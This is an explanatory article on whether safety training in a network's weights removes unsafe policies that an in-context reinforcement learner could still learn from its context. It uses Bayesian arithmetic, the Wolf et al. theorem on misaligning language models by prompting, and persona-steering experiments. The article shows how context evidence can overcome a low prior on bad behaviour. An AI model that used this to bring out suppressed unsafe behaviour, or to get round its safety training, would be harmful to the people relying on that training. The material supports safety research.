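# Does safety training in the weights limit what an in-context reinforcement learner can learn later?

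## What is an in-context reinforcement learner, and where can safety training act on it?

An in-context reinforcement learner is a neural network that improves at a new task by using the record of its own attempts, while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Researchers have built such systems mainly for small control problems, such as finding a hidden spot in a room, choosing among slot machines or steering a simulated robot. Safety training means any change to the weights that aims at safer behaviour. It ends before the system meets the new task and starts learning from its attempts.

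Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is a run of steps from start to end, and the return is the total reward in an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. After each batch of experience, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights of the network that computes the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Everything the agent has learned is stored in these weights, so it stops improving if the updates stop.

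An in-context reinforcement learner keeps improving after its weights stop being updated. Its policy has the form π_θ(a | o, C), which is the probability of action a given the current observation o and a context C, with fixed weights θ. The context is the agent's own history of observations, actions and rewards, often over several episodes. As C grows, the same network behaves differently, and ideally better. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) also requires that the context contain evidence the model can use to adapt its later decisions to the task, so that the term doesn't cover every model with a prompt. The common hypothesis is that the network runs some learning algorithm internally each time it computes an action. Researchers disagree about how general that algorithm is, and the answer depends a good deal on how the network acquired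 it.

### Algorithm distillation, step by step

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained such agents by imitation. Unusually, the model imitates a learner, including its mistakes, rather than an expert.

One of their test environments, DarkRoom, is a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal in one cell. The agent starts every episode in the middle and observes only its own coordinates, so at first it can find the goal only by chance. An episode lasts 20 steps, and at each step the agent can move left, right, up or down, or stay put. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Each of the 81 possible goal cells defines a separate task, and within a task the goal stays in the same cell from one episode to the next.

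The method starts with an ordinary learning algorithm. For DarkRoom, Laskin and colleagues used A3C, a standard algorithm that updates weights by gradient steps. They ran it from scratch on one randomly drawn task after another and saved every observation, action and reward. The record of one run is called a learning history, and they collected 2,000. Early in a DarkRoom history, the agent wanders aimlessly. Later it reaches the goal now and then, and by the end it walks straight there.

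Next they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the action at each step of these histories. Training minimises the sum, over all steps t and all histories, of

−log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t),

where h_{t−1} is the history up to the previous step and o_t the present observation. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the action that the A3C agent really took. Full histories are too long to fit, so the network trains on windows cut out of them, and the length of the window turns out to be decisive. A window of a few steps shows an agent at one level of skill, and the network can do no better than copy that level. A window of several episodes shows an agent getting better, and then the best guess about the next action is what a slightly better agent would do. In the experiments, the first signs of in-context learning appeared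 when the window reached about one episode, and near-optimal learning took two to four.

Then they froze the weights and placed the transformer, with an empty context, in a room where it had to find a goal. Each step went into the context, and once the window was full, the oldest step dropped out. Over successive episodes, the return rose to near its best level. The distilled learner also needed much less experience than A3C, although A3C ended with a slightly higher return.

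Laskin and colleagues ran two variations on the experiment that bear on safety training, though they ran them for other purposes. In the first, they trained a model on every tenth episode from the histories of a single A3C agent, and it learned faster in context than the algorithm that generated the histories. Editing the histories had changed how the frozen model would later learn, not just how well it would act at the end. In the second, they filled the context in advance with steps from a near-random, half-trained or near-expert policy, and the distilled model improved on whichever it received until it was close to optimal. Someone else can therefore supply the agent's context, and what the agent can come to do depends on what they might put there.

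A control model had the same architecture and the same long windows but was trained only on expert behaviour. In DarkRoom its performance stayed flat or fell. The model has to search for the hidden goal, and the expert data contained no searching.

### Two other routes to the same kind of agent

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) had earlier produced in-context learning in *RL²* by training on reward. Their agent is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, and it keeps that state across several episodes of each randomly drawn task. The training algorithm maximizes total reward over all those episodes, so a network that explores early and exploits later scores best. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changes in internal state as fast adaptation. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning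 Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the same method to language models, training them on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing them on quite different ones, such as Mastermind and Maze.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained an in-context learner without a record of an agent improving. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a state and a sample of experience from a task, and learns to predict the best action in that state. During training, a policy that already solves the task supplies the correct action. They proved that, under idealised conditions, the trained model behaves like posterior sampling, which draws a guess about the task according to its probability and acts on that guess. In a 10-by-10 DarkRoom, on 20 goals held out of training, the model earned an average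 return of 61.5 when given experience from random actions that had earned 1.1. Algorithm distillation did worse with the same random data because it is trained to produce a policy somewhat better than the one in its context, not necessarily the best policy.

### Does the agent learn, or only recognise the task?

In *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, a LessWrong post, Sam Marks (2022) argued that a frozen network's steady improvement could come from something much simpler than learning. DarkRoom tasks differ only in where the goal is, so an agent can improve by following one short rule: if the context holds an episode that ended in reward, it goes to where that episode ended, and otherwise it moves more or less at random. Marks suspected that the model had learned roughly this rule, plus a tendency to act as clumsily as the agent in its context. Such a model adapts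 by task identification, which means it works out which of the known tasks it is facing and could not adapt to a task of another kind. He would have counted it as strong evidence of a reasonably general learning algorithm if an agent trained on DarkRoom had then learned in context to collect keys and unlock boxes.

Marks attributed the expert-only control's failure to its training data, so the failure need not count against this view, even though the control had the same network and the same windows. Expert episodes all end at the goal, so the rewards in that data never vary, and a network trained on them cannot learn to respond differently when a reward is missing.

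In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues deliberately made the test differ from the training. The agent chose among ten slot-machine arms. In training, odd-numbered arms were more likely to pay 95% of the time; in the test, even-numbered arms were. The distilled model did nearly as well as the hand-designed algorithm it had imitated, but RL² did not generalise to the test. A model that had memorised which arms tend to pay could not have matched the distilled model's result. But a model using a rule like Marks's could have, because "try the arms and stay with one that pays" works whichever arms pay. The experiment therefore narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it.

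They also varied the number of training tasks, using a version of DarkRoom where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. This version has 6,561 possible tasks. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 of them showed no in-context learning on new ones. Models trained on 37 to 151 showed some, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. Whether a model learns anything it can use on new tasks therefore depends a lot on the variety of its training tasks.

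In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) looked for the rule inside the network. Following Lee and colleagues, they trained a small transformer on 5-by-5 grids and, separately, on branching mazes. Each location in every test environment had a new random code, so the model could not recognise a place from training. In the grid, the model behaved almost optimally after encountering the reward once. When the context showed only a roundabout route to the goal, the model took a shortcut in over 60% of test runs, against 2% for a random policy, often through cells that the context had never shown. Its internal activity encoded the agent's position and the angle to the goal, and it seems to choose the action that points that way. Blocking its access to memories of the cells in between did not impair its decisions, which is evidence against step-by-step route planning. In the branching mazes,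 the model instead tagged the remembered steps that lay on the path from the entrance to the reward, and otherwise headed back towards the entrance.

This evidence partly supports both sides. The model worked out the layout of a place it had never seen, which is more than picking an entry from a list, but it used a method that suits only flat grids.

A small experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder for the recognition view to explain. They built a DarkRoom with three possible tasks and trained the model on expert demonstrations of only two. At test time it faced the third, and its context again held only demonstrations of the other two. The model combined pieces of them into a path to the third goal. The room is tiny, but nobody had demonstrated that path to the model. In other settings, the model may have little left to learn once it has identified the task. *AMAGO* (2023) reports that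 in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, success rates level off within the first attempt, and that in preliminary tests on the versions with 10 and 45 kinds of task, even short contexts could identify the task.

More recent work treats the distinction as one of degree. *OmniRL* (2025) trains on hundreds of thousands of decision problems with random transitions and rewards. It describes a trade-off in which agents that identify tasks solve familiar ones from little experience but often fail elsewhere, while general in-context learners also handle unseen tasks but need far more experience in the context. The published version, *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang et al.), concludes that wider generalisation may require both more varied training and longer adaptation. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024)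 rejects a sharp distinction altogether. It argues that any training data in which earlier items help predict later ones will produce some in-context learning, ranging from plain memory to complex adaptation.

Marks was also sceptical about scale. The reason given in the discussion under his post is that such an agent can use only what is in its context window. In DarkRoom, it can learn all it needs from one successful episode, but in a large environment with random transitions, the evidence would leave the window before much had accumulated. A comment from about two years later contains the same forecast, that in-context reinforcement learning will contribute very little compared with ordinary training. This may prove right about how capable these agents will become, but a weak learner can still learn something harmful.

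The dispute matters in practice for safety training, though the following is inference, not a measured result. If an agent only identifies which of its training tasks it faces, a context can elicit little beyond the behaviour learned on those tasks, so leaving out unsafe tasks might prevent the matching behaviour. A more general learner could use reward to learn behaviour that was absent from every training history.

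### Cost, budget and the points where safety training acts

None of the agents so far has any notion of harm. DarkRoom pays for reaching the goal and is indifferent to what happens on the way. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe their method as the first to promote safe adaptation in agents of this type, and they start by adding a second signal. After every action the agent receives a cost, separate from the reward, which measures harm at that step. The user sets a budget, written δ, for the total cost of an episode. If G(τ_k) is the return of the k-th episode in a new task and G_c(τ_k) its total cost, the aim is to

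maximise E[ΣG(τ_k)], subject to E[G_c(τ_k)] ≤ δ for every episode k.

Suppose some cells in a DarkRoom hold obstacles, and each collision counts as 1 toward a budget of 2. The agent should find the goal while averaging no more than two collisions per episode.

Most of the difficulty comes from the words "for every episode." An ordinary agent explores during training, so a developer can wait until training ends to judge whether it is safe. An in-context learner explores while in use, and it must stay within its budget from the first episode, when its context is empty and it doesn't yet know where the obstacles are. The budget holds only in expectation, so a single episode may exceed it without breaking the rule.

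Developers can change the weights of such an agent at three stages, and each stage has its own kind of safety training.

Filtering acts on the data before the network trains. A developer can discard the learning histories in which the agent runs into obstacles, cut out those stretches, or collect histories from a teacher that tries to stay within a budget, as Moeini and colleagues do in Safe AD, their comparison method. The effect depends on the training route. RL² keeps no stored histories, so the nearest equivalent is choosing the training tasks. With the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, filtering may accomplish less than expected. Lee and colleagues proved, again under idealised conditions, that the trained model does not depend on which algorithm gathered the experience, provided that the algorithm acted only on what it had observed and that the same experience remains possible. Under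 those conditions, replacing a reckless exploration algorithm with a cautious one would not change the model. A developer would instead have to change the correct answers used in training, from the action that earns most to the action that earns most within the budget.

Penalties act during training. The developer subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, so weights that lead to high-cost behaviour score worse. For an agent that trains on reward, as in RL², this directly changes the objective. In algorithm distillation, the transformer trains only to predict actions, and its loss contains no reward. The developer has to add the penalty to the teacher's reward instead, and it affects the transformer only through the teacher's learning histories.

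Fine-tuning comes after the main training and before the weights are frozen. The network can already learn in context because of its earlier training, and the developer trains it further on examples of safe behaviour or rewards it for behaving safely. This works with all the training routes, and it is the only kind of safety training available to someone who receives a finished model.

Once the system is in use, the network is frozen and only the context changes. Each context C gives the network a policy, π_θ(· | ·, C), and the model's reachable policies are those produced by contexts that could realistically arise. The prior is the distribution over behaviors before the context holds any evidence about the current task. A safety test on a fresh agent with an empty context measures this prior. If the agent avoids every obstacle in such a test, it may be that no realistic context would make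 it behave otherwise, or that such a context has not come up yet. The question is therefore whether safety training removes unsafe policies from the reachable set or only lowers their prior probability.

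## What is the difference between an unlikely policy and an unreachable one?

Testing a fresh agent can't show whether a policy is unlikely or unreachable, so we need a theory of how context affects a frozen network's behavior. The best-developed theory is Bayesian. It treats the trained network as if it held a list of possible tasks, gave each a prior probability, and revised these probabilities as the context filled.

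### Where the prior comes from

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explained why ordinary training should produce such a network, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Their simplest case is prediction. The training procedure draws a task θ at random with probability P(θ), generates a sequence of observations from it, and trains the network to predict each observation x_t from the earlier ones, x_<t. Then it resets the network's memory and draws another task. The network never receives the identity of the task, so its predictions have to do well on average over all the tasks that could have produced the sequence so far. With the loss −log π(x_t | x_<t), the best possible predictor is

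π*(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) · P(x_t | θ, x_<t).

The first factor is the posterior, the probability of θ given the context. It weights the second factor, which is the prediction someone would make if they knew the task was θ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior P(θ) times the probability of the context so far under task θ. The prior is how often each task came up in training.

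Coin tossing is the standard illustration. If training uses coins of every possible bias equally often, the best predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t tosses. This probability starts at one half and moves towards the coin's true bias as tosses accumulate. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on such coins, and its memory states formed nearly the same pattern as those of a program that counts heads and tails.

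The formula also shows how much protection a low prior gives. The best predictor's probability for a whole sequence is a sum over tasks, so it is at least P(θ*) times the probability under the true task θ*. Taking logarithms shows that its total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most −log P(θ*). For a task with a prior of 0.0001, this bound is about 9.2 nats, however long the sequence is. A low prior therefore delays adaptation until enough evidence has come in, and the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of how rare the task was.

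An agent also has to choose actions, and how it would ideally choose them depends on its training. Training on reward, as in RL², leads towards a Bayes-optimal agent, which gets as much reward as possible on average over the training tasks. Training on an expert's correct actions leads to posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues proved this for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, assuming that the trained network reproduces exactly, for every context, how often each action was correct in the training data. The prior is then the distribution of training tasks, so an unsafe action has zero probability in a given state unless it is correct there in some training task that the context has not ruled out.

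Algorithm distillation uses the same kind of log loss, so its ideal result is also a weighted average, here of what the teacher would do next in each task and at each stage of its learning. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits Laskin and colleagues' finding that a distilled model continues from the level of skill shown in its context.

It also has an awkward consequence for safety. Ortega and colleagues designed their posterior-sampling agent not to treat its own past actions as evidence. The agent chose those actions without knowing the task, so only the observations that followed should change the posterior. A distilled model lacks this safeguard because the actions in its training data always came from the teacher. If it takes a few careless actions, its context resembles the history of a careless teacher, and its posterior should shift toward that kind of teacher.

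*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed slot machine tasks, all small and with known optimal solutions. Recurrent networks were trained on episodes of 20 steps and compared with exact Bayesian agents. The networks made almost the same predictions and earned almost the same rewards, and separate training runs all converged on the Bayesian solution. The networks' memory probably held unnecessary information, such as the order of coin tosses when the counts would have been enough.

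Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) made the corresponding argument for language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the start of a document what sort it is. A prompt containing worked examples looks unlike an ordinary document, but Xie and colleagues proved that a model could still infer what the examples have in common, at least for artificial text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states.

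### How much evidence overturns a prior

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turns the theory into a formula for how the probability of a behaviour grows with the number of examples in the context. Suppose there are M possible tasks. Task m has prior probability ρ_m and assigns probability P_m to an example of the behaviour. The context contains n identical examples, which are independent given the task.

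The derivation takes three steps. Since the examples are independent, task m gives the whole context a probability of P_m multiplied by itself n times, or P_m^n. Bayes' rule then gives task m the posterior

ρ_m P_m^n / Σ_j ρ_j P_j^n.

The probability that the next example shows the same behaviour is the average of the P_m, weighted by these posteriors:

p(next | n) = Σ_m ρ_m P_m^(n+1) / Σ_m ρ_m P_m^n.

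For practical use, Arora and colleagues reduced this to two competing explanations and added one more term:

p(next | n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)].

The plus sign marks the task that the examples come from, and the minus sign marks the alternative. K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. A language model reads an example in many small pieces, and some examples are more informative than others, so one example may not count as exactly one update. If K is 0.5, the model needs twice as many examples to learn as much as it would if K were 1.

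The derivation depends on the examples being identical. If they varied, the posterior would differ from one context to another, and the formula would be an approximation because the average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages.

Suppose an unsafe task gives each observed example a probability of 0.8, a safe task gives it 0.4, and the learner updates once per example. Each example then doubles the odds of the unsafe task relative to the safe one. If the unsafe task has a prior of 0.1, its odds start at 1 to 9, and the two tasks become equally likely after log₂ 9, or about 3.2, examples. If its prior is 0.0001, its odds start at 1 to 9,999, and this takes about 13.3 examples. The table gives the probability that the next example shows the same behaviour. In the fourth column, the unsafe task gives each example a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

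| Examples in the context | Unsafe prior 0.1 | Unsafe prior 0.0001 | Unsafe prior 0.1, with 0.8 lowered to 0.5 | Unsafe prior 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Making the unsafe task a thousand times rarer delayed the crossing by about ten examples and did nothing to the end point of 0.8. In general the crossing comes at

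n* = log(ρ⁻/ρ⁺) / [K · log(P⁺/P⁻)].

Because the prior enters only through its logarithm, even a prior of one in a trillion would hold out for just 40 examples.

Lowering 0.8 to 0.5 means that each example multiplies the odds by only 1.25. With a prior of 0.1, the crossing then comes after about 9.8 examples, and the probability of the behaviour can never exceed 0.5. If the examples had the same probability, 0.4, under both the unsafe task and the safe one, they would carry no information about which task it was, and the posterior would stay at 0.1 however many examples there were.

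If the prior is exactly zero, however, multiplying it by any amount of evidence still gives zero, so the last column never changes.

With an empty context, though, the last column is almost identical to the column for a prior of 0.0001. The exact probabilities are 0.40000 and 0.40004. A tester who could only count outcomes would need roughly 150 million trials to bring the sampling error down to the size of that difference. But after 20 examples, one agent shows the behaviour twice as often as the other.

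Safety training could change the prior, the probabilities within each task or the efficiency K, and each would affect the learning curve differently. A lower prior delays the rise, a lower P⁺ also reduces the final level, and a lower K stretches the whole curve. Arora and colleagues used the law to work out which of these had changed in fine-tuned models.

Real contexts are rarely so uniform. If each step has two possible outcomes, the unsafe task might give the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, while the safe task gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Each first outcome then doubles the odds of the unsafe task, and each second outcome cuts them to a third. In a history generated by the unsafe task, the second outcome occurs about one time in five, so the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.8 · ln 2 − 0.2 · ln 3, or about 0.33 per step. That is roughly half the gain from uniform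 examples, and a prior of 0.1 takes about 6.6 steps to reach even odds. This average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly evidence accumulates that data came from one source rather than another.

### A theorem about prompts

The same divergence appears in a theorem that Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved about language models. They score every sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A model's overall behaviour is the average score of the sentences it generates. They then split the model's distribution over text, before any prompt, into a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

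P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The weight α is the prior of the bad component. The theorem requires α to be greater than zero and the bad component's average score to be at most some negative number γ. It also requires the two components to stay distinguishable. On text that the bad component generates, the log probability it assigns to each further sentence must exceed the other component's by more than a fixed amount β on average, however long the text already is.

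If these conditions hold, for any margin ε, however small, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The right prompt therefore makes the model behave about as badly as its bad component, no matter how small α was. The proof constructs such a prompt, and Wolf and colleagues used the same construction to misalign models of the LLaMA family. By the arithmetic of the two-task example, the prompt should need roughly log(1/α)/β sentences to give the components equal weight.

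The result also holds for some common defences. Under the same conditions, choosing the best-scoring of several answers does not guarantee good behaviour. If we also assume a limit on how much the evidence can vary between texts, an instruction at the start of the context to behave well doesn't guarantee it either, and a user can misalign the model over a conversation of short messages. Wolf and colleagues also report preliminary signs that fine-tuning on human feedback makes the bad component easier to distinguish. If this holds up, such training could lower α while making each sentence of a bad prompt more effective.

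Wolf and colleagues summarise their theorem as covering any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing. Its conditions are narrower than this, so it does not show that every unlikely behaviour is reachable. The theorem assumes that the model's distribution can be split into two components, one of which is persistently bad and remains distinguishable from the other over texts of any length. Any distribution can be split in two, but there may not be a split that meets these conditions.

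Suppose an agent runs into an obstacle on 1% of its steps, at random, whatever its context contains. Single collisions are fairly common, but the policy of always driving through obstacles is unreachable because the agent doesn't treat past collisions as evidence about what to do next. An agent that never collided in a thousand test episodes could be less safe, if it gave a weight of 0.0001 to a coherent policy of driving through obstacles and its context could strengthen that policy.

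So the overall rate of unsafe behaviour is a poor guide to what an agent could learn. Predicting that requires measuring whether unsafe behaviour in the context makes further unsafe behaviour more likely, and by how much.

The theorem concerns text that someone chooses and gives to the model. So it applies most directly to an in-context reinforcement learner whose history someone else can supply, and less directly to one that must gather its own evidence by acting.

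### Zero probabilities and finite contexts

If only a prior of exactly zero makes a policy unreachable, it matters whether a neural network can have one. For its outputs, the usual answer is no. A network that chooses among actions computes a score z_a for each action a and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

An exponential is never zero, so every action keeps some probability in every context. In practice, an action's probability can still be zero, because computers round very small numbers to zero and some systems always take the action with the highest score.

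Softmax gives every action a positive probability, but that doesn't settle whether safety training can make an unsafe policy unreachable. The Bayesian argument requires a positive weight on the whole policy, which evidence can then increase. Suppose an agent takes the unsafe action with a probability of one in a million at every step, regardless of its context. An episode of 20 unsafe steps then has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, which is positive, but no experience makes it larger.

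The other complication, a finite context window, favours safety. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues allows prompts of any length, though they note that one can restrict the mathematics to texts that fit a model's context window. With a finite window, a small enough prior has the same effect as a prior of zero, because the window can't hold enough evidence to overturn it.

How small the prior on the unsafe task must be to make the unsafe policy unreachable depends on how much evidence each step provides. In DarkRoom, near-optimal learning took a context window of two to four episodes of 20 steps each. Suppose only the outcome of each episode were informative, and each outcome doubled the odds of the unsafe task. Four episodes would multiply the odds by 16, which is enough to overturn a prior of 0.1 but far too little to overturn a prior of 0.0001. Running the agent for longer would not raise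 that multiplier, because the oldest steps drop out of the window as new ones enter. If every step doubled the odds, the same window would multiply them by about 10²⁴, and a prior of 0.0001 would give no real protection.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the corresponding quantities in a safety-trained agent. But they show that whether a policy is unreachable depends on the context window and the environment as well as the network. A developer may make a policy reachable without changing its prior, by giving the agent a longer context window or moving it to an environment where each step gives it more information.

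### Are trained networks really Bayesian?

All of this assumes that the network updates as Bayes' rule prescribes. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the ideal solution a very strong one. The network must be able to represent that solution, and training must converge on it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) claims that a trained network is nearly indistinguishable from an exact Bayesian predictor if the same two conditions hold. Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks simple enough to meet both conditions, and warned that more complex tasks may not. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) raises the possibility that networks operate mostly in a suboptimal regime that Bayesian theory describes poorly.

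A close fit to data doesn't prove that language models are Bayesian learners, because curves with no Bayesian basis can fit just as well. Arora and colleagues found this for a logistic curve and for power laws, so they do not claim to have proved it.

More specific evidence of a departure from Bayes comes from how fast evidence accumulates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the account in terms of log odds:

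log odds of the behaviour = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, and γ is the strength of the evidence. (These γ and α are unrelated to those of Wolf and colleagues.) For an exact Bayesian with identical examples, α would be zero and every example would count equally. Earlier studies found that language models learn more slowly than this as the number of examples grows, so Bigelow and colleagues allow α to be positive, which makes each new example add less than the one before. The crossing then occurs at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

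This correction makes a low prior considerably more protective. With the numbers from the worked example and α set to 0.5 for illustration, it takes 10 examples instead of 3.2 to overcome a prior of 0.1, and about 177 instead of 13.3 to overcome a prior of 0.0001. The end point is the same as before if the context is long enough.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled its context with up to 128 answers in the character of, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured how likely the next answer was to match. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. In their account, this changes the model's prior, or starting point, but not the evidence. When they steered against a character, the model needed more examples to adopt it, but with many examples the behaviour came close to its maximum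 at every steering strength. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with measurements on data held out from the fit.

This comes close to showing directly that changing a prior postpones a behaviour without removing it. However, the formula describes averages better than individual responses, it covers only a choice between two characters, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Steering also acts on activations while the model runs, so the experiment does not show what safety training does to the weights.

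Fang and Rajan traced the mechanism in one agent, a transformer that solves mazes. The network works out partial results while it reads its context, stores them alongside its memories of individual steps, and retrieves them when it has to act. This looks quite unlike a table of tasks and probabilities. They concluded that it matched neither of the two standard kinds of reinforcement learning, one of which stores the value of each action while the other plans with a model of the environment. The network had also learned from its training mazes that moves can be reversed. It could find its way back from places it had visited only after finding the reward, while a standard value-learning algorithm given the same experience did worse.

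None of this refutes the Bayesian account, which describes an agent's behaviour and not how the agent computes it. Fang and Rajan compared their network with value-learning algorithms, so their results don't show how far it is from the Bayesian optimum. But the mechanism matters once the context is unlike anything in training. As Ortega and colleagues point out, the theory determines the network's response only to histories that training covered. For other histories, especially those longer than the training sequences, the response depends on how the network generalises. This includes unsafe histories that a developer has kept out of the training data.

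Raventós and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* that this generalisation can depend on the number of training tasks. They trained transformers on varying numbers of straight-line relationships, which the models had to fit from examples in the context. With few relationships in training, the model behaved like a Bayesian whose prior covered only those relationships, and it failed on new ones. Above a certain number, it also solved new ones, and its answers resembled those of a method whose prior covers every possible relationship. The title calls this "non-Bayesian" because a strict Bayesian with the true training distribution as its prior would have considered only the training relationships, however many there were. Bigelow and colleagues list the same work among the results that a Bayesian framework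 can capture. The two descriptions are compatible if the network acts on a broader prior than its training data would justify.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer must have done something similar in DarkRoom. A Bayesian whose prior covered only the training goals would assign the 20 held-out goals zero probability, and no amount of experience would lead it to look for them. Yet the trained network regularly found them. Deleting all unsafe tasks from the training data makes their frequency in the data zero, but their prior probability in the network depends on how it generalises from the remaining tasks.

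## Does removing unsafe training histories remove the behaviour they show?

No published study appears to have removed the unsafe histories, trained a model on the rest, and then checked whether reward brings the unsafe behaviour back. The available evidence comes from experiments that edited training histories for other purposes, mostly to improve the learner's performance. They show, by several measures, that editing the histories changes how an in-context learner behaves.

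### Filtering for performance

A model that imitates whole learning histories also imitates their faults, such as stretches where the teacher got stuck or lost a skill. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to reduce this problem before training. The method, learning history filtering, scores every history and keeps the better ones more often.

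The score has two parts, both computed from the returns of the episodes in one history. The first measures improvement:

improvement = (mean return + highest return − lowest return) / (2 · R_max),

where R_max is the highest return available in that environment. The second measures stability:

stability = 1 − (average drop in return) / R_max,

where the average covers only those episodes that earned less than the one before. The full score is U = improvement + λ · stability, and Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main experiments. Within each environment, the method keeps a history with probability

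(U − U_min) / (U_max − U_min).

It goes through the histories repeatedly until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Good histories therefore appear several times, and the worst one in each environment never appears.

Suppose the best possible return is 10 and there are three histories of four episodes each. The first has returns of 0, 5, 10 and 10, and scores 1.81. The second comes from a teacher who is already an expert and earns 10 every time, and it scores 1.5. The third has returns of 0, 6, 2 and 8, and scores 1.2. The method would keep the first history on every pass, the second about half the time, and the third never. The score is higher for visible learning than for constant success, which makes sense given that Laskin and colleagues' model learned nothing in context when it had trained only on expert behaviour.

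Chen and colleagues collected 100 histories per environment with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. They trained three kinds of in-context learner with and without filtering: algorithm distillation, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, and a variant of distillation that also plans ahead. Filtering raised the average return during testing for every learner in each of four versions of DarkRoom. For algorithm distillation, the gain was 25% in the basic room but only 2% to 5% in the other three versions. When they replaced 30% of the teachers with agents that acted at random, filtering helped more, and the gain in the basic room rose to 91%. On eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, the average gain was 12% for algorithm distillation and 46% for the planning variant, although each did slightly worse on one task. These figures come from three training runs per condition.

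The Decision-Pretrained Transformer's gains, which averaged 12%, are a little surprising because Lee and colleagues had proved that, under idealised conditions, the choice of algorithm that gathers the experience doesn't affect the trained model. But filtering by results is not quite the same as choosing an algorithm, and a small network trained on limited data doesn't meet the idealised conditions. So in practice, a developer who filters the experience can change this kind of model too, even if the correct answers used in training stay the same.

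The filter scores histories only on their returns, not on safety, and Chen and colleagues leave a separate cost signal to future work. If the filter were used unchanged in a room with obstacles, it might favour the less safe histories. Suppose a teacher finds a short route through an obstacle that earns 10, and later learns to go round it and earns 8. With returns of 0, 10, 8 and 8, its history scores about 1.63. A teacher that kept driving through the obstacle, with returns of 0, 10, 10 and 10, would score about 1.88. The first history scores lower because the formula counts the drop from 10 to 8 as a loss of skill, although the teacher has learned to avoid the obstacle.

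Noise distillation also shows how much the make-up of the histories matters. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which needs no learning algorithm as a teacher. The developer takes a policy that already performs well, replaces most of its actions with random ones, and lowers the share of random actions from episode to episode. Performance rises over the resulting histories even though the policy itself does not change, and a transformer trained on them still improves in context.

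The method was less successful when safety mattered. Moeini and colleagues tried a noise-based version of Safe AD and found that optimal behaviour with added noise lacked the diversity needed to adapt to out-of-distribution tasks. A more specific reason, which they did not test, may also be that mistakes in these artificial histories fade on a schedule, regardless of their consequences. A model could learn from such a history that behaviour improves over time, but not that it should change course after a collision.

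### Safe AD labels costly behaviour and keeps it

Safe AD takes its histories from an algorithm designed to keep the agent's cost within a limit. Moeini and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward. The algorithm raises the multiplier when the agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Over a run, the agent therefore learns both to earn reward and to stay within the limit, and it may often exceed the limit early in the history.

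The transformer then learns to predict the teacher's actions from the history and two extra numbers, the reward and the cost still to come in the episode. During training, the developer can read both off the finished record. At test time, the user supplies them as targets, so a low target for cost should produce cautious behaviour and a high one bolder behaviour.

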